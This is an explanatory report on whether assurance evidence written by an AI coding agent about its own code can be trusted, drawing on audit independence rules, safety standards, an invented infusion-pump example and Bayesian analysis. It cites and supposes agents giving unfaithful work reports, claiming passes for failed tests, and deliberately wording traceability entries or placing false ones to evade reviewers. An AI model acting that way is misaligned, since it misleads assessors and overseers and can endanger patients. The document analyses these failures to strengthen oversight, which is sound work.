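# Can assurance evidence written by the AI agent that wrote the code be trusted?

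## What the evidence consists of and how one agent comes to write all of it

Assurance evidence is the documents and records that a software developer gives to an assessor, the person or body who must decide whether the software is fit for use. It usually includes a list of requirements, a table linking them to code and tests, the test results, a measurement of how much of the code the tests ran, and an argument that the system is safe. In some industries, part of this evidence is compulsory. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), a proposal for building requirement links into source code, developers must trace their requirements under the standards for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) and aircraft (DO-178C).

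AI coding agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps by editing files and running commands. They can now produce software and its assurance evidence together. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 developers in which about 66% used AI assistants or agents to write software. If the agent also writes the evidence, the code and the evidence have the same author, which certification rules on independence exist to limit.

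### The documents and what an assessor does with them

A requirement is a checkable statement of something the software must do. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who build or certify aviation software, describes a set of requirements as a finite list of behaviours and features. A tester can work through that list even though nobody can test every possible input to a program. The assessor judges everything else against the requirements.

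A trace link is a recorded claim that a piece of code implements a requirement, or that a test checks it. Links are often not one-to-one. In eTour, a tourism system that researchers use as a benchmark, the requirement for leaving feedback on a visited site links to six Java files. According to Banerjee and colleagues, only two of the six use wording close to the requirement's, so finding the other four means working out what the code does.

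The traceability matrix is the table of these links, typically with a row for each requirement and columns for design, code and tests. NASA requires its projects to keep links that people can follow in both directions, and the guidance in NASA's *SWE-052* explains what to look for. An empty cell points to a requirement that nobody has tested. Reading backwards from the code turns up "orphans", which are pieces of code with no matching requirement. Both checks can find missing links but not incorrect ones.

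A test runs the program on an input and checks the output against a test oracle, usually an assertion written into the test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". Judging that answer requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. The expected answer could come from a written specification or from the existing code. An oracle taken from the code accepts whatever the code does now, so it will catch later changes but miss a bug that is already there. An assessor looking at a passed test therefore needs to know where the expected answer came from.

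A coverage report measures which parts of the code ran during testing. It comes in several strengths:

- Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the testing author Glenford Myers, who called it so weak that people generally consider it useless.
- Branch coverage (roughly what aviation engineers call decision coverage) requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false.
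- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The tutorial's example is the decision "A or B". Suppose a pump should stop if a sensor trips (A) or a nurse presses a button (B). One test trips the sensor, and the pump stops. A second test does neither, and the pump keeps running. These two tests achieve full branch coverage, but both would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the button. MC/DC needs a third test, in which only the button is pressed. In general, MC/DC takes at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For 10 conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. DO-178B, the aviation guidance in force when the tutorial appeared, called for MC/DC only in the most critical class of software.

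Assessors use coverage to judge whether testing has gone far enough and to find code that the tests never reached. In aviation, to "exercise" code means that the code ran and someone compared its behaviour with the requirement, but a coverage tool measures only whether the code ran.

A work report is the agent's own account of what it changed, ran and established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely watch each step, so the report is often their main record of the work. Agents that pick up the job in a later session also depend on it. In one of the paper's cases, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every database command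 because each chunk of commands began with a comment, so it never created the tables.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, not only safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. Engineers often draw it as a tree. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) gives a small example, whose top claim is that a control system is "acceptably safe to operate". Two narrower claims support it: that the developers have dealt with all identified hazards, and that they built the software with a rigour suited to those hazards. Matrices, test results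 and coverage reports sit at the bottom as evidence. The assessor uses the tree to see what each item is supposed to prove and to check whether it does.

### One agent run

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into tested code with trace links. Its five agents have job titles (requirement refiner, designer, developer, tester, validator), but in each trial all five ran on the same language model.

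The refiner first rewrites the requirements. Where a sentence lacks a subject, the model infers one, so that "Check that..." becomes "The system checks that...". A parser then checks that the result has the right grammatical form, but it cannot check that the meaning is unchanged. The designer draws diagrams from the rewritten text, and the developer writes code from the diagrams. The tester reads the rewritten requirements and the new code, writes tests, and runs them. If any fail, the developer tries again, up to five times.

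The last step is tracing. The model matches each requirement to a design element, and an ordinary program then parses the code to find a definition or method call that matches each design element. The parser can't detect when the model has matched a requirement to the wrong element. The system reports missing links back to the agents, which revise their work for up to three rounds. Even with this loop, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the code passed only 53.63% of the researchers' test cases for eTour. Current models are much stronger, but the result shows that a system can trace its requirements carefully and still implement many of them incorrectly.

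TraceDev does not produce a safety case, but other systems produce these later documents. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes an add-on skill that helps agents document medical-device software, including a matrix linking requirements to verification evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues had an agent search a company's technical files and draft 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring product. Their automatic checker checks whether the wording of the evidence supports the wording of the claim, and they state that it does not verify the evidence itself.

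Some designs include more outside checking than others. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents RADIANT, in which a person writes only the requirement model. Agents sharing one dialogue history generate the later models and the trace links, but a separate verification tool tests the behaviour model for faults such as deadlock. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) treats a utility's existing documentation as the only specification and has agents derive the test oracle from it, which avoids copying expected answers from the code.

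Put together, a full run leaves the assessor with documents of mixed origin:

| Output | What a program computes | What the model composes |
|---|---|---|
| Restated requirements | At most a check of their form | The wording, and so the meaning |
| Code | Whether it compiles | The code |
| Tests | Whether they run | The inputs and the oracle |
| Test log | Passes, failures, timings | Nothing, if the log comes straight from the test runner |
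| Coverage report | The percentages | Often the settings, such as which files to measure |
| Traceability matrix | Whether the named files and tests exist | The judgement that a test checks a requirement |
| Work report | Usually nothing | All of it |
| Safety case | At most a check of its structure | Claims, arguments and the choice of evidence |

A computed figure also becomes composed text once the agent retypes it in a summary. And a genuine tool result may apply to an earlier version of a file. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, repeatedly had this problem with an agent that edits models of car systems. The agent reported success and the earlier tool runs had passed, but the model replaced "::" with "." when it wrote the final file, which then no longer compiled. In response, they stored the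 last version that had passed the tools' checks and fell back on it.

### An infusion pump that passes everything

Infusion pumps push drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. They are a common test bed for safety research, partly because open reference designs are available. According to the University of Pennsylvania's project page, FDA researchers started the project that published these designs in response to extensive safety problems with real pumps. The pump in the example below is invented.

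One of its requirements reads: "On detecting a blockage in the line, the pump shall stop its motor within 2 seconds." If the motor keeps turning, the patient gets no drug while pressure builds in the tube. When the blockage clears, the stored drug can arrive all at once. The FDA guidance lists this kind of bolus (a single large dose) among the things a manufacturer should consider.

The agent reads the requirement as "sound an alarm within 2 seconds". This is a plausible mistake. *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), a published specification for a real type of pain-relief pump, calls for an alarm and a halt when something blocks the line to the patient, but an alarm without a halt when the drug flows too slowly. A blocked line also makes the drug flow too slowly, so the two cases are easy to confuse.

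The agent writes a function that switches on the alarm when the sensor detects a blockage, then writes two tests. The first simulates a blockage and checks that the alarm is sounding 2 seconds later. The second simulates a clear line and checks that the alarm is silent. Both tests pass. Statement and branch coverage are 100%, as is MC/DC coverage, because the decision has only one condition. The command to stop the motor is missing, but the coverage results don't show this because coverage tools measure only the code that was written.

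The matrix row for the requirement names the function, the test and the result "pass". Every cell in the row is filled, and the function traces to a requirement. The work report reads "blockage response implemented, all tests passing". In the safety case, the claim is that the pump controls the hazard of a blocked line, the argument is that it responds within the required 2 seconds, and the evidence is the test and the coverage figure. "Responds" could mean either stopping or beeping. The documents are all consistent with one another, even though the pump keeps pumping against the blockage.

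An assessor who compared the original requirement with the test's assertion would see the mismatch in a minute. But the matrix for a large project may have thousands of rows, and assessors rely on it partly to avoid making this comparison for each one.

### Three questions to ask of a record

The first question about any of these documents is whether the event it records took place. A log of a test that nobody ran can still look plausible, with a sensible test name and a realistic running time.

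Even if the event did happen, the record may describe it wrongly. An agent might run 42 tests, see two fail, and write that all passed. Cheng's broken file is another example, because the tools had approved a version of it, but the agent's report of success was not true of the version it delivered. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records can support. A claim of the second kind might be true, but the assessor has been given no reason to believe it.

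The remaining question is whether an accurate record of a real event is relevant to the claim it is meant to support. The pump's test log passes the first two questions, because the tests ran and passed and the log records this correctly. But the log is irrelevant to whether the motor stops. The error is in the matrix row, which links an accurate test result to this requirement on the false judgement that the test checks it. Tamper-proof logs would not prevent that error, though they would help a lot with a test that was reported but never ran.

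The agent's motive is a separate question. It could have written the pump's matrix row after an honest misreading. It could have been careless, noticing that no test checked the motor but writing "pass" anyway because the row was nearly right. Or it could have worked out that the motor would keep running and chosen words that would get past a reviewer. All three could produce exactly the same row, and the pump would be equally dangerous in each case. The difference matters when an assessor checks the rest of the file. After an honest misreading, the assessor can learn something from a random sample of other rows. But an agent set on deceiving could put its false entries where it expected nobody to look, so a clean sample would be much weaker evidence.

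## What audit and certification rules mean by independent

Financial auditors and safety engineers had rules about who may check whose work long before AI agents could write code. Most of these rules let a company or developer produce its own evidence but restrict who may judge it. An assessor could therefore accept the infusion pump's test log as a starting point, as long as someone other than its author examined it. Depending on the rule and the danger, that person could be a colleague of the author or come from another department or organisation.

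### Financial audit

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on them. If the firm also helped prepare the figures, it is checking its own work. Accountants call the resulting risk the self-review threat. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines it as the threat that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier work, done by themselves or by others in their firm, on which they now rely.

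Before a firm sells another service to an audit client, the code requires it to consider whether the results could affect the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, and whether the audit team will then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both are possible and the client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, the firm may not provide the service. The code states that no safeguard can make the threat acceptable in that case.

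For other clients, safeguards may be enough, such as using people from outside the audit team or having an uninvolved reviewer check the work. Bookkeeping for these clients must also be "routine or mechanical", meaning the client has already made any judgements it requires. Adding up invoices would qualify, but deciding which account an expense belongs in would not. The same test applies when the service is automated, so the firm still has to consider what the technology does and whether its output depends on the firm's expertise or judgement.

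US-listed companies come under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* sets out, the Commission looks first at whether an arrangement does any of four things:

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work;
- makes the auditor act as the client's management or employee;
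- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned firms in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022) against treating the rule's list of banned arrangements as a checklist. He added that safeguards cannot cure a violation, even where other bodies' rules might accept those safeguards.

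These rules govern the auditor. *AS 1105* covers the use of the client's own records as evidence. It is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Auditors may use information that the company produced, but they must first test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. They must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

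Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company than from inside it, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than through someone else. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Auditors can go further by recalculating figures or by independently repeating a procedure that staff carried out, which is called "reperformance". In these terms, a coding agent's work report is like a staff member's answer to a question, and rerunning its tests is reperformance.

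According to the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, the pump's agent could write a hundred more tests based on its misreading of the requirement, and all of them would pass.

A newer paragraph covers information, such as a bank record, that the company receives from an outside source and gives the auditor in electronic form. PCAOB (2025) confirmed that it applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Auditors have to learn where the information came from and how the company handled it. They then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over its handling. A test runner's log raises the same problem when an agent passes it on, since the agent could have altered it.

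AS 1105 also treats independence as a matter of degree. When a company hires a specialist, for instance to value its property, the auditor considers how much the company can influence the specialist's judgement through employment, fees or family ties. The greater that influence, the more persuasive the evidence must be that the specialist's work is sound.

Auditors often fall short of these requirements. Of the deficiencies the board's inspectors found in their 2021 and 2022 cycles, 17% involved too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of company information and other data, or of the controls over it. These auditors were legally independent, but they relied on information they had not tested enough.

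### Safety engineering

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012, sorts aviation software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, and gives each level a list of objectives. Developers must meet some of these "with independence", which means that someone other than the author verifies an item, such as a requirement or a piece of code, and that the developer documents the separation. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, gives a count of these objectives that is three higher than another common count at every level from A to D.

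| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence (common count) | With independence (Rapita Systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the lower count, the only objectives that require independence at Levels C and D are in quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans and standards. The engineer who wrote Level C code may therefore also verify it, even though Level C covers software whose failure can be "major", meaning that it can significantly reduce an aircraft's safety margin.

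*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) writes out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case. It gives independence its own branch only at Levels B and A, and notes that the "warrants", the reasons why evidence supports a conclusion, are difficult to discern. A rule that doesn't explain why a second person helps gives little guidance on whether a second copy of an AI model would help in the same way.

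DO-178C defines independence in terms of people, but it allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's verification. If nobody checks the tool's output, the developer must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades independence more finely. The grades apply to what it calls confirmation measures, which include reviews of key documents and the overall safety assessment:

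- I0: the check is recommended, and someone other than the author must do it if it takes place.
- I1: the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the checker must come from outside the author's team and report to a different immediate boss.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

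The required grade of independence generally rises with the danger. For the most hazardous class of function, which could include braking or steering, a review of the safety case requires grade I3.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly grades the independence of safety assessors: an independent person, an independent department or an independent organisation. The highest of its four integrity levels requires an independent organisation. At the middle levels, the choice depends partly on how complex and novel the design and technology are. A team using AI agents to write safety software for the first time would find it hard to justify choosing the less independent assessor.

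IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, divides independence by type:

- Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control the verifiers' budget, so it can't end an awkward investigation by cutting off the money.

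NASA runs its Independent Verification and Validation programme this way, from a facility in West Virginia. For its highest-priority missions, the agency funds the work centrally instead of having the project under review pay for it.

Under the IEEE standard, verifiers should also normally use their own tools for testing and analysis. They may share tools such as compilers, or a simulator that would cost too much to duplicate, but they must then test the shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the product. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to the problem of a coding agent and a testing agent that share a model.

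### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Article 43 sets out how a provider of a "high-risk" AI system must show that the system meets the law's requirements, and the procedure depends on what the system is used for.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. This procedure is called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the product meets the requirements, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

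The provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may choose internal control only if it has applied recognised European standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it has to go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. AI in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure, which often involves a notified body for riskier products.

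The Act regulates AI systems, so it doesn't cover ordinary software just because an AI agent wrote it. In Europe the pump's code, which contains no AI, would fall under medical device law whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

### The arguments for and against self-assessment

One argument for self-assessment is that developers know their product best. An outsider has to learn the design before finding anything subtle in it. The US Air Force had a similar problem with independent verification teams, according to a committee report from National Academies Press. The Air Force told the committee that the teams found errors everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence encouraged developers to do better work. But the further a team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived, and a serious design error costs much more to fix after the design is complete.

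Independence also costs money and limits choice. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described hearing from a company whose audit committee felt that independence rules had left it no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Large multinational companies can use only the few firms that operate worldwide, and a firm that already sells them other services may be ineligible to audit them.

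The third argument is that a company is legally answerable for any false declaration it signs about its own product, so it has a reason to check. An outside certificate could weaken that incentive if the company came to treat safety as the certifier's job.

The case against letting people check their own work starts with the self-review threat. People who misunderstood a requirement when they built something will probably misunderstand it again when they check it. They may also want to ship the product, and liability deters them only if someone discovers the fault and traces it to them. *AI cannot audit itself and the profession knows why*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, applies this argument to AI companies, objecting that the same institution develops, evaluates and certifies an AI system. It calls the result "merely assertion".

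AI agents weaken some of the arguments for self-assessment. When an agent wrote both the code and the documents, the people who sign for them may know little more about the design than an outsider does. Agents also reduce the work of writing documents much more than the work of examining them, so self-assessment saves work partly by skipping the examination. The argument from legal accountability holds up better, because a regulator can still hold the company responsible, as the FDA did in 2026, even though it can't fine an agent.

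### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators inspected the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025, and the agency sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on April 2, 2026. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* (2026) describes it as the agency's first warning letter relating to AI.

The company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Specifications set requirements such as a drug's strength and purity, and master records describe how staff must make and check each batch.

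Nobody at the company had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy or for compliance with the manufacturing rules. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. This rule long predates generative AI and doesn't mention it. In its letter, the FDA treated the missing review as a violation in itself and identified no specific error in an AI-written document.

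The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, without gathering evidence that the process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. A reviewer who checked only the documents the agent had written could have missed this too, because the problem was a missing document. A traceability matrix has the same weakness because it has no row for a requirement that everyone forgot.

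Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. That person can be an employee, so the FDA does not require an outside assessor for each document. The FDA also advises Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before the company asks the FDA to close the case.

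The investigators also saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several parts of the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it didn't adequately test ingredients for a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings. Two of its products, which it sold as relief for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

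The plant had many other problems, so the letter doesn't show how the FDA would treat a clean, well-run plant whose only fault was an unreviewed AI-written procedure. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites an attorney who said the action does not mean the agency opposes AI.

One violation did not involve AI but raised the same problem of trust. Purolea accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the suppliers' own test results, without establishing that those tests were reliable. Like the PCAOB's position on company records, the FDA's position is that a buyer may use the producer's evidence but must test whether the producer is reliable.

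### Guidance on generative AI

The most detailed guidance of 2026 comes from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC announced it in March in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* and called it the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance is for firms that use generative AI and AI agents in their own audits, so it covers the auditor's tools but not the client's.

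FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five ways in which a language model's output can fail: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It also warns that small errors can become large ones when components of a system process each other's output. One remedy it gives is to have a second model review the first one's work, because different models may have different abilities and biases, so the second could notice what the first missed. The guidance says that even the same model can provide "meaningful review" if its instructions give it different priorities from those it had when it wrote the output.

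The FRC presents model review as a quality control safeguard, alongside testing the tool, training staff and human review. It does not say that such a review meets any independence requirement. It lets firms reduce human review for a tool that has consistently done well in tests, provided that staff know how to use it. An audit firm could accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure still lowered the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion.

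The FRC warns that an AI tool converted the web version of the guidance from a PDF and that no human verified the result, and it refers readers to the PDF for the official text. Readers therefore know how the FRC made the page and what to check it against, which is more than Purolea's documents offered.

US financial regulators have so far held back from writing detailed rules on AI. Hohl's office is reviewing the SEC's independence rules partly because of AI, but in June 2026 he said it was still in "listening mode", according to Ho. Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders not prescriptive rules for financial reporting* reported that SEC staff might publish reminders about using AI appropriately. They thought detailed rules would be hard to write while the tools were changing so quickly. In Britain, a group of accountancy bodies published a draft statement on the ethical use of AI for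 consultation in June, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026).

Much of the regulators' other work on AI concerns a different problem. The FAA's 2024 roadmap and the concept papers from EASA, its European counterpart, deal mainly with machine learning inside aviation systems. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications explicitly excludes the use of AI to draft the application. The existing rules still apply to an agent that writes ordinary flight software, so the developer must either verify the agent's output or qualify the agent as a tool.

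### Two agents on one model

Suppose one team builds the infusion pump with two agents, one that writes the code and one that writes and runs the tests. The agents have separate instructions and neither sees the other's conversation, but both run on the same model. The table applies each rule to this arrangement. Several of the rules come from other industries, so they apply to a pump only by analogy.

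| Rule | What the text decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IESBA code | Work by a colleague in the same firm still creates a self-review threat, so a second agent in the same team would not remove it | Whether two separate firms that use one model are reviewing their own work |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | The team could not act as its own auditor, and safeguards would not cure this | The same question about separate firms |
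| PCAOB AS 1105 | The team may submit the tests, but an auditor must test them or the controls over them | How much reliability the second agent adds |
| DO-178C, Levels A and B | For many objectives, someone other than the author has to verify the item, though a tool may do the equivalent | Whether a second agent counts as someone other than the author |
| DO-178C, Levels C and D | The author may verify the code, so one agent could do both jobs | How the team would meet the remaining quality assurance objectives with agents |
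| ISO 26262, I0 and I1 | The checker must be a different person | Whether an agent can count as a person |
| ISO 26262, I2 and I3 | The arrangement fails, because both agents belong to one team | Whether an outside checker may use the same model |
| IEC 61508 | The arrangement fails wherever the assessor must come from another department or organisation | Whether an agent can be the "independent person" at lower levels |
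| IEEE 1012 | Managerial and financial independence are missing, and a shared tool needs testing for errors it could hide | What test would be enough for a language model |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider may assess itself, with one agent or two | How closely the provider's staff must check what the agents wrote |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The arrangement fails, because the assessor must be independent of the provider | Whether the notified body may use the same model |
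| 21 CFR 211.22, as the FDA applied it to Purolea | A human from the quality unit must review and clear the output, however many agents worked on it | How thorough the review must be |

The hardest entries to interpret are those that require a different person. If the agents are tools, the engineer who runs them is the author of everything they produce, so the code and the tests have the same author and the arrangement fails even I1. If each agent counts as a separate worker, the arrangement passes. These standards were written when tools did not interpret requirements, so there was no reason to choose between the two readings.

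The first reading seems more sensible, since the engineer is the one who can be held responsible. But a team could satisfy it too easily, by giving the coding agent to one engineer and the testing agent to another. That would meet I1 on paper even if neither engineer read the original requirement closely. Both agents could then take "stop the motor" to mean "sound an alarm", and the faulty code would pass the test.

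The rules separate people because different people tend to make different mistakes and have different interests. Putting the two agents under different managers could separate their interests, for example by removing a shared deadline, but it would not give them different training, so it might do little to prevent shared mistakes. None of these texts addresses the empirical question of how often two copies of a model make the same error.

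The same gap appears when the assessor works for a different organisation. Suppose the pump's manufacturer sends its safety case to an outside body whose staff have no financial or managerial tie to the company. That body would meet the strictest organisational requirements in the table, but its staff might use the same model to check the safety case for problems. The model could then accept "responds within 2 seconds" for the same reason that it wrote the phrase. Of the engineering standards here, only IEEE 1012 would clearly require the outside body to test for this, through its clause on shared tools.

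## How much a favourable document should change an assessor's mind

Audit and certification rules cover who may check a piece of evidence, but not how strong it is. The likelihood ratio measures that strength by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If faulty code would pass a test almost as often as correct code, the ratio is close to 1 and a pass is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

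### From a passing test to a degree of belief

Suppose an assessor thinks, before seeing any test results, that the code has an 80% chance of meeting a requirement. As odds, that is 4 to 1 in favour. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Correct code should nearly always pass its tests. The examples here assume that it passes 99% of the time, leaving 1% for badly written tests. If the tests catch 25% of faults, 75% of faulty code also passes, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99 / 0.75 = 1.32. The odds that the code is correct rise from 4 to 5.28, which raises the probability from 80% to 84%.

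| Faults the tests catch | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass (from 80%) | Belief after a fail (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.15 | 82% | 22% |
| 25% | 1.32 | 84% | 14% |
| 95% | 19.8 | 98.8% | 4% |

These numbers are illustrative, although 25% and 14% are close to the rates that *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports for tests that a model wrote before and after generating faulty code. With tests this weak, a pass barely changes the assessor's mind, but a fail changes it a lot because correct code rarely fails.

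Some safety engineers already use this measure. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends judging evidence by measures such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as Good's measure. Taking the logarithm lets an assessor add the weights of independent pieces of evidence. About eleven independent passes from the 25% tests carry as much weight as one pass from the 95% tests.

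### When a passing report could appear anyway

The table assumes that the tests ran and that the report gives their true result. An assessor who has only an agent's report must allow for fabrication as well. Let *q* be the probability that a passing report appears whatever the truth, for example because the agent wrote it without running anything. The rest of the time, the report matches a real test run. With tests that catch 95% of faults, the likelihood ratio of a passing report is:

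[*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.99] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.05]

The top of this fraction is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. The bottom can't be less than *q*, because faulty code gets a passing report at least that often. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/*q*, however good the tests are.

| *q* | Upper limit (1/*q*) | Likelihood ratio with 95% tests | Belief after a passing report |
|---|---|---|---|
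| 0 | none | 19.8 | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16.6 | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10.2 | 97.6% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.1 | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 88.3% |

If one report in five would appear regardless, the ratio falls from 19.8 to about 4.1. Even tests that caught every fault would raise it only to just under 5.

The result is the same if the agent always runs the tests but reports one in five failures as a pass, because an invented pass matters only when the real test result was a fail.

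An assessor can remove this kind of doubt by rerunning the tests. With the 95% tests and *q* = 0.2, a passing rerun cuts the remaining doubt from about 6% to just over 1%. With the 25% tests, it cuts the doubt only from about 17% to 16%. It therefore makes sense to check how good the tests are before spending much effort on proving that they ran.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method treats these doubts separately. The assessor first establishes what the evidence is, such as a measured level of test coverage, and then judges what it means for the system. They normally set the probability of the first step to 1, because the claim should simply describe the evidence, but they allow assessors to estimate it separately. Assessors need to make that estimate when an agent has written a report about its own work.

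### Several documents based on one misreading

An assessor usually receives several favourable documents. If they are independent, the assessor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose a test log, a matrix row and a safety-case entry each have a ratio of 3 on their own. Their product is 27, which raises belief from 80% to just over 99%.

But if the agent wrote the matrix row and the safety-case entry from the test log, those two documents would look the same whether the code was correct or not. Once the assessor has seen the log, each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is still 3, and belief rises only to 92%. In general, the ratio for a second document has to take the first into account:

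P(second document | first document, claim true) / P(second document | first document, claim false)

The infusion pump's documents depend on each other in this way because they all rest on the agent's misreading of "stop its motor" as "sound an alarm". Code with this fault passes the agent's tests as often as correct code would, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence against the misreading.

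The same tests could still be good at finding other faults, such as a wrong variable name. Suppose that half of all faults are misreadings that the tests share, and that the tests catch 95% of the rest. Faulty code then passes 52.5% of the time, and the ratio is about 1.9. More tests based on the same reading could not raise it above 2. Shared misreadings limit the ratio much as fabrication does, even when every document is an honest record.

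### Why separate authors can still fail together

One possible remedy is to have different people write the code and the tests. How much this helps depends on how often they would make the same mistake. Researchers studied a version of this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems used "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

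Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that programs can be written independently and still not fail independently. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so θ varies. For one particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

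E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If the programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The variance is never negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless all inputs are equally hard.

Two extremes show how large the effect can be when programs fail on 10% of inputs on average:

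- If every input has a 10% chance of causing a failure, the variance is zero and both programs fail together 1% of the time.
- If a tenth of the inputs defeat every program and the rest defeat none, both programs fail together 10% of the time. A second program then adds nothing.

The same reasoning can apply to people reading requirements. If some requirements are clear and a few are easy to misread, separate readers will tend to misread the same few.

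Eckhardt and Lee also considered a hypothetical population of programs that each fail on about 1 input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, it would take 17. If more than half of the population would fail on a certain input, adding programs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

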